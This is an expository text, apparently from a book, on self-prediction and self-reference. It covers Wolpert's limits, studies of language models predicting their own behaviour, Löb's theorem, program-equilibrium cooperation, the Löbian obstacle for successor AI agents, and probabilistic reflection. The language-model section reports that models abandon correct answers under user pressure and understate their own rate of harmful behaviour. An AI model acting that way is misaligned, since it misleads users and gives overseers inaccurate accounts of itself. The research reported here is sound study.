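They also expect, too pessimistically, that there will generally be no correct prediction when an act depends on the prediction of it. A yes-or-no act can depend on a yes-or-no prediction in only four ways: the agent always acts, never acts, does what is predicted, or does the opposite. A correct prediction is impossible only in the last case.

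### Limits that no computing power removes

David Wolpert derived limits on prediction that hold for computers of any power in any universe, including a finite and deterministic one. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) defines an "inference device" as anything that can be set up in different ways and ends up answering yes or no, such as a computer, a person remembering last week, or an astronomer with a telescope. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, some set-up guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?" The answer must be correct in every possible history of the universe in which the device has that set-up.

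No device can infer everything, because it cannot infer its own answer. To do so, it would need a set-up in which it correctly answers "Will your answer be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer isn't no. If it answers no, it is wrong because its answer is no. Adding a second device to handle that question doesn't help, because the two together count as one larger device that can't infer its own answer either.

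Wolpert also proves that two devices can't infer each other if any set-up of one is compatible with any set-up of the other. Suppose Bob must say whether Alice's answer is "yes", while Alice must say whether Bob's answer is "no". If Bob is right, his answer matches Alice's, but if Alice is right, their answers differ, so they can't both be right. The theorem doesn't cover devices whose set-ups constrain each other.

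These theorems rule out a guarantee of success on every question, which a single failure would break, but they allow a device to answer most questions about itself correctly. Wolpert rejects an earlier claim that a prediction can't take account of its audience's reaction to it, arguing that control engineers have methods for handling such effects. A program that finds in its code an instruction to ring a bell at noon, and has no tendency to defy its own predictions, can correctly predict that it will ring the bell. This example counts against Takács, who goes much further than the theorems and concludes that a physical agent cannot predict its own future states.

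### Summarising oneself

A forecaster rarely needs a complete self-model. Economists often represent a central bank by a single equation, such as the rule John Taylor proposed in 1993, under which the interest rate rises by 1.5 points for each point of inflation and also responds to output. A bank could use the same equation to represent itself. The equation leaves out the committee's arguments and what the bank would do in a banking crisis, so it is least reliable when the bank departs from its habits.

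The influence strength L limits how much an error in the self-model can affect the forecast. Suppose the analyst forecasting the bill, whose reaction function was f(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, makes a rough guess that she will publish 60%. That would give the bill a 54% chance, so she publishes 54%, and the real chance becomes 51.6%. Her forecast is wrong by 2.4 points, which is 0.4 times the 6 points by which she misjudged what she would publish. In general, if a forecaster expects to publish q and publishes p = f(q) instead, her error is |p − f(p)| = |f(q) − f(p)|, which is at most L|q − p|. With L at 0.05, a self-model that was wrong by 10 points would make the forecast wrong by at most half a point.

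If L is close enough to zero, the agent can leave herself out of her model, just as an astronomer in Rummens and Cuypers' example ignores the tiny gravitational effect that her calculations have on Jupiter.

The bound does not help where the public's reaction is discontinuous, because a tiny error in the agent's prediction of itself can then reverse the outcome. It also does not help someone like the driver among ten thousand who all reason alike, because if she misjudges her own choice of road, she misjudges everyone else's too.

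### Do language models know what they will do?

Researchers have tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour, and whether they predict it better than other models can. The comparison is needed because a model might predict itself well just by knowing how language models usually behave.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of short answers they had not yet given, such as the second character. They trained both the model being predicted and a rival on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. On new sets of prompts, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-4o further to change its behaviour,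 without including any questions about itself. Its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out internally what they would reply and then reading off the second character. This need not start a regress, because the simulated task is to finish a sentence, which involves no self-prediction. Self-simulation would also explain why the models couldn't predict the length of their responses or the sentiment of a film review they would write. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and a review is too long to simulate that way. The models also didn't always predict themselves better than another model could. GPT-4o predicted whether Llama would give way to a user's pressure slightly better than Llama did (76.5% to 74.5%).

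Later evidence is mixed. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models could tell their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their wording is, from a prompt and the sentence they wrote in response. They judged themselves no better than they judged other models, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanation of its behaviour helps other models predict what it will do. Models' own explanations helped more than those written by outside models, even stronger ones.

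Recent models still make simple mistakes when predicting their own answers. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, added a short misleading statement to a school mathematics problem whose answer was 623. GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine trials out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten, though both had predicted that the addition would not change their answer. Training improved self-prediction in three families of models, but Zeng and colleagues found no consistent sign that the improvement came from inside knowledge. A model can sometimes test how it would answer such a question instead of predicting it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) let models send an altered question to a separate copy of themselves and see its answer. This simulation ends as long as the copy answers the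 question without calling another copy.

A forecaster that influences a population needs to know how it will tend to act across many situations, and the evidence for special self-knowledge is weakest for this kind of prediction. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured twelve models on nine tests, including how often they abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They then compared several ways of predicting how each model's behaviour would vary from one situation to another. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the behaviour, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together and 0 that the predictions did not track the behaviour.

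| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's view of itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's view of itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's view of capable AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' views of themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

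The models' answers about themselves matched their own behaviour barely better than other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). The most advanced models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge. Asking models about themselves did bias their answers, as they estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour to be about 15 points lower than that of AI agents in general.

These findings are compatible with the earlier success on short answers. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes the second character of a reply while producing the reply, so training can teach it to report that character. But no single computation contains how often the model gives way to users across hundreds of conversations.

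Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training improved some narrow self-predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before training. They call this a fixed-point problem. A developer could measure the new behaviour and train the model again, but, like repeated corrections to a forecast, the process might never settle.

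## What Löb's theorem says about self-prediction

When a program reasons about its own code, as the navigation app did, its most reliable conclusions are the ones it can formally prove, because a machine can check every step of a proof. Löb's theorem, published by Martin Löb in 1955, limits what such a program can prove about its own proofs. It also allows some programs to predict each other even when a regress seems unavoidable.

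### Proofs about proofs

A formal system has a precise language, a list of axioms and rules of inference. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms describe the whole numbers, addition and multiplication. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A system is consistent if it doesn't prove a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true.

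In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to give every sentence and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores a text file as a string of digits. The claim that a given list of lines proves a given sentence then becomes a statement about two numbers, which Peano arithmetic (PA) can express and check by calculation. The same method turns statements about computer programs into arithmetic, so PA can prove facts such as "this program never sends more than 500 cars an hour to one road".

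For any sentence x, □x is the arithmetical sentence meaning "some number codes a proof of x", or "x is provable" for short. Löb's theorem relies on three facts about □, called the derivability conditions:

1. If the system proves x, it also proves □x. Any proof of x has a code number, and the system can confirm by calculation that this number codes a proof of x.
2. The system proves □(x → y) → (□x → □y), where the arrow means "if … then". Given a proof of "if x, then y" and a proof of x, one can write them one after the other and add y as the last line.
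3. The system proves □x → □□x. In words, if x is provable, then it is provable that x is provable.

The first condition applies only to sentences that the system has proved. The third is a statement inside the system, and it holds even if nobody knows whether x has a proof. Logicians prove it by carrying out the argument for the first condition within the system, which takes about a dozen pages according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of a logic textbook. PA meets all three conditions, as do the stronger systems that can formalise most of mathematics.

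### The theorem and its proof

Löb's theorem states that if a system meeting these conditions proves □x → x, then it proves x.

The sentence □x → x means "if x is provable, then x". If PA is sound, this sentence is true for every x, but by Löb's theorem PA can prove it only when PA can also prove x. For example, PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4, so it also proves, trivially, that if "2 + 2 = 4" is provable then 2 + 2 = 4. If it proved the corresponding sentence for "2 + 2 = 5", it would also prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

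The proof resembles a paradox that the logician Haskell Curry published in 1942. Let S be the sentence "If S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then if S is true, Santa Claus exists, and since we supposed S is true, he exists. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. That is what S says, so S is true and Santa Claus exists. The same reasoning would prove any conclusion. It can't be repeated in PA, because a consistent PA has no formula that means "true". PA does have a formula that means "provable", and Löb's proof uses that instead.

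Let ψ be a sentence equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then x". The diagonal lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists, by much the same trick as a quine uses. The system then proves each line below.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → x) | Construction of ψ |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → x)) | Line 1, left to right, and condition 1 |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → x) | Line 2 and condition 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □x) | Line 3 and condition 2 |
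| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | Condition 3 |
| 6 | □ψ → □x | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □x → x | The theorem's assumption |
| 8 | □ψ → x | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | ψ | Line 1, right to left, and line 8 |
| 10 | □ψ | Line 9 and condition 1 |
| 11 | x | Lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 2 to 6 show that if ψ is provable, so is x. With the assumption in line 7, it follows that if ψ is provable, then x. Since this is what ψ means, the system has proved ψ. By condition 1 it can also prove that ψ is provable, and x follows.

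Someone who tried to get x directly from line 7 would face a regress. She would need a proof of x, for which she would need a proof that x is provable, and so on. The sentence ψ avoids this by referring to itself, and no line in the proof has more than two boxes nested inside each other. (Payor's lemma, a close relative of Löb's theorem, has a proof that needs no self-referential sentence.)

### Consistency and Henkin's question

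Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where x is a false sentence, such as 0 = 1. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so "0 = 1 is not provable" means that the system is consistent. That statement is equivalent to "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", because an "if" sentence with a false conclusion is true exactly when its condition is false. By Löb's theorem, a system that proved this would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system that meets the three conditions therefore can't prove its own consistency. Gödel proved this in 1931 by a different method.

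A system's proof of its own consistency would offer little reassurance anyway, since an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency too. The theorem is a more serious problem for attempts to justify a strong system with a weaker one, because the weaker system can't prove the stronger one's consistency if the stronger one can't prove it itself. Adding the consistency of PA to PA as a new axiom gives a system, PA+1, which proves that PA is consistent but can't prove that PA+1 is.

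Löb proved his theorem to answer a question that the logician Leon Henkin had asked in 1952. Gödel had used a sentence G equivalent to "G is not provable", which no consistent system of this kind can prove. Henkin asked whether the system proves a sentence H equivalent to "H is provable". By Löb's theorem it does, because the equivalence includes □H → H. Without the theorem the answer is not obvious, since H could be provable and true, or unprovable and false, without any apparent contradiction.

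Only one answer to Henkin's question is possible, although the question resembles the case of Merton's bank, where forecasts of 2% and 95% could both be correct. This follows from a general theorem. If a definition mentions the sentence being defined only inside a □, the system can prove that any two sentences fitting it are equivalent. G is equivalent to the statement that the system is consistent, and H to a trivial truth such as 0 = 0. A sentence asserting that its own negation is provable is equivalent to the statement that the system is inconsistent.

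### Trusting a successor

Suppose a program runs a power station and may take an action only after proving that it is safe. Its engineers want to replace it with a faster program that follows the same rule and uses the same formal system. A short argument for approving the replacement is that the successor will act only on proofs of safety and anything it proves is true, so its actions will be safe. To show that anything the successor proves is true, the old program needs □x → x for every x of the form "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions that it could prove safe itself. It would have to prove each of the successor's actions safe in advance, which would defeat the purpose of having a successor.

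Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) call this the "Löbian obstacle" in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They use "tiling" for agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

If the successor handed over its proof that opening a certain valve is safe, the old program could check the proof line by line without having to trust the successor. But *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that delegation requires the old program to endorse every judgement its successor might make, although it can't even affirm that its own present reasoning is sound. It has the same difficulty with its own future. If it deletes a proof and keeps only a note that it once proved the valve safe, it can't conclude from the note that the valve is safe without assuming that what it proves is true.

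A program can avoid the obstacle by choosing a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₁ be PA together with the axiom "if PA proves x, then x" for every x, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. A program that reasons in T₅ can trust one that reasons in T₄, but after five replacements the power station would have a program that reasons in PA and couldn't approve another like itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents that avoids this decline. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* explains that each agent in such a sequence can justify activating the next, and that none reasons in a system weaker than one fixed at the start.

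The philosopher Graham Priest, writing in Inference (2021), would rather change the logic. He argues that to prove something is to establish it, so □x → x seems true by the meaning of "prove", and a good axiom system for arithmetic should prove it for every x. Some systems do this using a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. But they also prove some contradictions, including both G and its negation, and they give up modus ponens, the rule that leads from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B". This is a serious drawback for an agent, which would have no general way to get from "if this action is provably safe, then it is safe" and a proof of safety to the conclusion that the action is safe.

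A similar problem affects models of knowledge and belief. Logicians often describe an ideal reasoner by reading □x as "the reasoner knows x" or "believes x", while keeping the three conditions. Standard logics of knowledge then add □x → x, because nobody can know something false. KD45, a common logic of belief, adds only that the reasoner never believes a contradiction. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that both kinds of logic become inconsistent if the reasoner can also form self-referential sentences like ψ. By Löb's theorem, adding □x → x makes every x provable, and adding that the reasoner never believes a contradiction makes a contradiction provable. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the problem.

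The successor may still be safe despite the obstacle. An engineer who is confident that PA is sound can approve it at once, because she isn't limited to what PA proves. The obstacle applies to agents that require proof in their own system. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that agents who reason with probabilities avoid it.

### Two programs that wait for each other

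Löb's theorem can also help a program predict itself. Suppose a program searches all the proofs in PA for one that shows it will ring a bell, and rings the bell as soon as it finds one. Let x be "the program rings the bell". PA can prove □x → x from the program's code, because the code makes the program ring the bell if a proof of x exists. PA therefore proves x by Löb's theorem, so the program eventually finds a proof and rings the bell.

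The same reasoning can produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player gains a point by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that play this game once, after reading each other's source code.

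A program could simulate its opponent and copy the opponent's choice, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. A program could instead cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Two copies would then cooperate, but each would defect against a program that differed only by an extra comment in its code.

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is such a proof and defects otherwise. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

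Two FairBots seem bound to defect against each other, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither is instructed to go first. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe putting a version of this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and academics. After discussing it in small groups for about five minutes, around 95% predicted that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect. Many people expect a regress in which one program must prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on, so no finite proof could be long enough.

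They are wrong, and the proof is short. Let A mean "the first program cooperates" and B mean "the second program cooperates".

1. The first program's code gives □B → A, and the second's gives □A → B.
2. So if A and B are both provable, both programs cooperate.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains all that one needs to prove A and to prove B. Therefore □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

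Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. Neither program has to simulate the other or trace what the other concludes about it. Löb's theorem requires only that both can prove from the code that a proof of joint cooperation would lead to joint cooperation.

Two versions of FairBot will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems prove everything in some common system that is strong enough for the argument.

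A small change to FairBot's rule reverses the result. Critch and colleagues describe a program called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems more generous than FairBot because it cooperates by default. A proof that both will defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. When mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look self-consistent, the outcome depends on which one the programs need a proof of before they choose it.

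Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen between human institutions. Suppose two organisations have each adopted a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will, and each has inspected the other's rules and staff. They could sign a document predicting that they will cooperate. This might be enough to make both act, even though the document, unlike a contract, would add no means of enforcement. By the same reasoning, two organisations that cooperate only because they can't yet predict each other's defection might start to defect when they open their records. These are conjectures, and Barasz and colleagues are more cautious, since their results depend on a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and, perhaps, impossibly long computations.

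A weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, getting 2 points when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but not with programs that always cooperate.

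For the second proof, PrudentBot needs the stronger system PA+1. FairBot defects against a constant defector because PA has no proof that the defector will cooperate. But PA can't prove that no such proof exists, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything, and PA can't prove its own consistency.

### Searches with a limit

FairBot as described isn't a practical program, because a search through all possible proofs may never end. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, replaces □x with □ₖx, meaning "x has a proof of at most k characters". His FairBotₖ tries every possible proof up to that length and defects if none shows that its opponent will cooperate, so it always stops. With a limit of 10 characters, a program can't even prove that a constant defector will defect, but with a limit of a billion it easily can.

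The original theorem doesn't settle what two copies of FairBotₖ will do, because the proof that they will cooperate might be longer than k characters. Critch's bounded version accounts for this limit on proof length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate". If the system proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then it also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The same holds if the proof limit grows more slowly than k, as long as it grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k.

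The proof fits within the limit because its length hardly depends on k. A single proof of some fixed length, N characters, shows that p(k) is true for every k above the threshold. Applying this result to a particular k takes only a few more lines, which include k written out. Critch estimates the total at about 2N characters, plus a constant and the number of digits in k. If N were 10,000, the proof for k = 1,000,000 would take little more than 20,000 characters, so a FairBot with a limit of a million would find it, provided the threshold was below a million.

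The two programs may also have different code and different limits. Critch shows that they will cooperate if both limits are high enough, as long as each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and each allows extra length for proofs about opponents with long code.

Searching through every string in alphabetical order would still be impractically slow, because the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds for any search order. If both programs tried the known proof of cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second.

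Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved the bounded theorem and the cooperation result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The formalisation is about 159,000 lines long. It also removes an assumption about the third derivability condition, which in the bounded setting concerns the work needed to check a proof inside the system. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this work grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved only that it grows no faster than the 16th power of the length. This weaker bound is enough because the argument only requires checking proofs that are very short compared with k.

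Duclaux and colleagues also worked out what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD, a problem Critch and colleagues had left open. FairBot looks for a proof that CUPOD will cooperate, and CUPOD looks for a proof that FairBot will defect. In their formal system, swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The swap turns a proof that one program is looking for into a proof that the other is looking for, so the two searches succeed or fail together. If they succeeded, FairBot would cooperate while CUPOD defected, which is impossible because FairBot can't be exploited. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

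Even people who work with Löb's theorem can mispredict its consequences. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection, and they expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show that, with a high enough limit on its proof search, it defects against every program. A proof that it will defect also proves that it won't cooperate, so the statement "if it cooperates, its opponent defects" is trivially true. Such a proof is spurious, meaning that it is valid only because the agent acts on it.

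A program's behavior is harder to predict after a failed search than after a successful one. Suppose that whenever a search up to k characters fails, the system could prove what the program does next in at most k characters. Consider a program that searches up to k characters for a proof that it will defect against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. So the search fails and the program defects. But by our supposition, the system can then prove in at most k characters that the program defects, and the search would have found that proof. The supposition is therefore false, and predicting what a program does after a failed search can take a longer proof than the search covered.

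This leaves some encounters unresolved. Suppose FairBotₖ meets a program that searches up to k characters for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, and cooperates if it finds none. The search will fail, so the program will cooperate. To cooperate in return, FairBotₖ must prove in at most k characters that the program will cooperate, which requires proving that the program's search fails. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. If it does, the proof system can also prove, in about k characters, that it contains no contradiction of about that length, which is also an open question. Lewis and Richardson's predictor needed more steps than the person it was predicting, and FairBot may likewise need a higher limit than its opponent.

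## Self-reference with degrees of belief

Löb's theorem is about proofs, and a pollster who gives candidate A a 60% chance of winning hasn't proved anything. The theorem applies to forecasters only if strong belief behaves enough like proof, and the two differ in one crucial respect. Because of this difference, forecasters avoid the Löbian obstacle, but they also lose the automatic cooperation that the theorem guaranteed between two FairBots.

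### Belief above a threshold

Let □x now mean that an agent has a threshold belief in x, that is, it gives x a probability above a fixed threshold c, such as 90%. Threshold belief treats 91% and 100% alike, but the difference matters when the agent combines two beliefs.

Suppose an analyst considers 100 equally likely ways an election could go. Turnout is low in 91 of them, and A loses in 82 of those. A wins in the other nine low-turnout cases and in all nine high-turnout cases. The analyst is 91% confident that turnout will be low. She is also 91% confident that "if turnout is low, A will lose", because only nine cases contradict it. Both figures meet her threshold for belief, so she believes both claims. But she is only 82% confident that A will lose, which is below her threshold, so she doesn't believe the conclusion that follows from her two beliefs.

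y can be false only if x is false or "if x, then y" is false. If the agent gives both of these premises a probability above c, each has a probability below 1 − c of being false, so y has a probability above 1 − 2(1 − c), or 2c − 1. When c is 0.9, this bound is 0.8. Each further premise with a probability above c lowers the bound by another 1 − c, so a conclusion from ten premises, each just over 90% probable, could have a probability close to zero.

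Löb's proof fails at line 4 for an agent with belief threshold c. That line combines □(□ψ → x) with □□ψ to get □x, but the agent may be uncertain of both beliefs, and together they guarantee x a probability of only 2c − 1. Line 3 still holds because one of the two sentences it combines is a theorem and has probability 1. Line 4 would also hold if the agent could prove that whenever it believes ψ, it is certain that it believes ψ, but a probabilistic version of the liar paradox rules this out.

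Löb's theorem is false for threshold belief, and the sentence 0 = 1 is a counterexample. An agent that can disprove 0 = 1, and can prove that its probabilities obey the usual laws, can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability of zero. It can therefore prove that it doesn't believe 0 = 1, which trivially implies that if it believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. If the theorem held, the agent could then prove 0 = 1. The same argument fails for PA only because the corresponding step would require PA to prove its own consistency, which it can't do.

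Degrees of belief let an agent trust itself and others like it. Unlike the program at the power station, such an agent can assign 99.9% probability to the claim that its successor judges safety correctly, without having examined any of the judgements, and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Comparing Payor & Löb* makes the point for a single agent. If belief means provability, an agent can trust its belief in x only if it already believes x, but an agent that uses probabilities can think its estimate for x is very likely accurate while giving x a low probability.

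With degrees of belief, cooperation is no longer guaranteed. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it assigns a probability above 90% to the other cooperating, and otherwise defects. If both start out confident, both cooperate, and if both start out doubtful, both defect. Their beliefs turn out to be right in either case. For the FairBots, Löb's theorem guaranteed that a proof of joint cooperation existed, so they cooperated. Nothing here settles which of the two outcomes occurs. The programs are like Merton's depositors, whose expectations about their bank come true whether they stay calm or panic.

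### A sentence about its own probability

The sentence "My probability for this sentence is below one half" is a probabilistic version of the liar. An agent who gives it 40% makes it true, and if she knows this is her probability, she can see that the sentence is true and should give it 100%. An agent who gives it 50% or more makes it false, and if she knows her own probability, she should give it zero. Here f(p) is 1 for every p below 0.5 and 0 for every other p, so f has no fixed point, as with the contrarian public.

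The contradiction depends on two assumptions: that the agent's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and that she knows what they are. According to Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, the philosopher Michael Caie used such a sentence in 2013 to argue against the first assumption. Campbell-Moore also considers banning such sentences, but objects that people can produce them by accident. For example, Smith, a candidate for prime minister, says that he doesn't have high credence in anything the next prime minister says today. He will win, though he doesn't know it, so his remark is partly about itself. A language that excluded every such remark would also exclude harmless ones, such as "Annie is certain that Billy is unsure about something".

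A close variant, "I do not believe this sentence", shows why line 4 of Löb's proof can't be repaired. Suppose an agent could prove that whenever it believes something, it is certain that it believes it. If it believed this sentence, it would be certain of believing it, and so certain that the sentence is false. It would then give the sentence probability 0, and so wouldn't believe it. The agent can follow this argument and prove that it doesn't believe the sentence. That is what the sentence states, so the agent has proved the sentence, gives it probability 1 and believes it, which is a contradiction.

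### Knowing one's probabilities almost exactly

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a repair in 2013, which came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls it a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem, which implies that a formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. In their logic, an agent knows each of its probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not exactly.

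Let P(x) be the probability that the agent actually gives to x, and let the same symbol inside quotation marks be the agent's own name for that number. The reflection principle holds for all fractions a and b:

if a < P(x) < b, then P("a < P(x) < b") = 1.

An agent that gives x a probability of 70% is therefore certain that the probability it gives x is between 69.999% and 70.001%, but it needn't be certain that this probability is exactly 70%.

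Under this principle, the agent can give the probabilistic liar only one probability, exactly 50%. If it gave the sentence less than 50%, it would be certain that it did, and would have to give the sentence 100%. If it gave the sentence more than 50%, it would be certain of that, and would have to give it 0%. At 50%, the agent is sure that its probability is extremely close to 50% but can't tell whether it is below 50%. An outsider can see that the sentence is false, since 50% is not below 50%. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes a version with 30% in place of 50%, where the agent thinks there is about a 30% chance that its probability is slightly under 30%, and a 70% chance that it is slightly over.

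Christiano and colleagues used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that such an agent is possible. The theorem extends Brouwer's to rules that return a set of answers instead of one. The proof matches each assignment of probabilities to sentences with a set of assignments, namely those that are certain of the facts the reflection principle lists about the original. It then finds an assignment that belongs to its own set. If an assignment gives the liar a probability of one half, its set contains assignments that give the liar any probability from 0 to 1. In Simon's drawing, the graph of f for a contrarian public jumps over the diagonal. Here, the range of probabilities forms a vertical line that fills the gap, so the graph has to cross the diagonal.

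The reflection principle doesn't always determine a single answer. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* considers the opposite sentence, "My probability for this sentence is above one half", and finds that the principle alone permits probabilities of 0, one half and 1. Its counterpart in arithmetic, Henkin's sentence, must be provable because of Löb's theorem. The version with degrees of belief is more like the bank run with three correct forecasts.

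A drawback of this repair is that the agent can satisfy the reflection principle but can't be certain that it does. If it were certain, and also sure that its beliefs obey the laws of probability, it could rule out giving the liar a probability below one half, since doing so would force it to give the liar probability 1. It would then be sure that the liar is false and give it probability zero, which it had just ruled out.

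The agent also has strange beliefs about numbers. It is certain that its probability for the liar is above 49%, above 49.9%, above 49.99%, and so on for any number of nines. Yet it gives a 50% chance that this probability is below 50%. A number below 50% must fall short by at least 1/n for some whole number n, but the agent gives zero probability to a gap that large for any particular n. Its beliefs are consistent only because it allows for whole numbers larger than 1, 2, 3 and every other ordinary number. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every agent of this kind gives all its probability to non-standard versions of arithmetic, which contain such numbers. The proof that such an agent exists also gives no way to compute its probabilities.

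### A machine that asks for its own output

Reflective oracles apply the same idea to programs. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle takes questions of the form "Does program M output 1 with probability above p?", where M outputs either 0 or 1. M can toss coins and ask the oracle questions, including questions about M itself. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

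Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong, because the program would never output 1, and an oracle that always answered no would be wrong, because the program would always output 1.

Suppose instead that the oracle answers yes with probability q, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below one half, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should always answer yes. If q is above one half, the oracle should always answer no. Only q = ½ is consistent. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the threshold in its query, and the oracle may randomise at the threshold. If the program's query used a threshold of 30% instead, the oracle would answer yes 70% of the time,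 and the program would output 1 the other 30%. Kakutani's theorem guarantees an oracle that is consistent in this way for all programs at once.

The program still contradicts every answer it receives, just as Takács's device lights the bulb that nobody predicted. Reading a single yes as a prediction that the program will output 1 on that run would be wrong every time. The oracle is consistent without predicting individual outputs because it only has to compare a probability with a threshold, and that probability already accounts for the oracle's own coin toss.

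No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but theorists use reflective oracles to define ideal agents that can reason about a world containing other agents as powerful as themselves.

### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction, a theory published in 2016, describes self-knowledge that a program can reach, though only in the long run. The program gives probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities, and revises them every day. Each probability acts as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so at a probability of 50%, anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The program is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader who computes reasonably fast and risks only a limited sum can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices.

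A logical inductor prices a new share each day for the sentence "On day n, the price of this share is below 50 cents", and its price approaches 50 cents as the days go by. If the price stayed at 40 cents, each sentence would be true, and a trader could gain 60 cents a day by buying. If it stayed at 60 cents, each sentence would be false, and a trader could gain 60 cents a day by selling. Neither price can last because a logical inductor doesn't allow unlimited profit.

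A trader who could switch from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents would make money at any price. The theory prevents this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. Grunberg and Modigliani placed the same condition on their market, and the existence proof again uses Brouwer's theorem.

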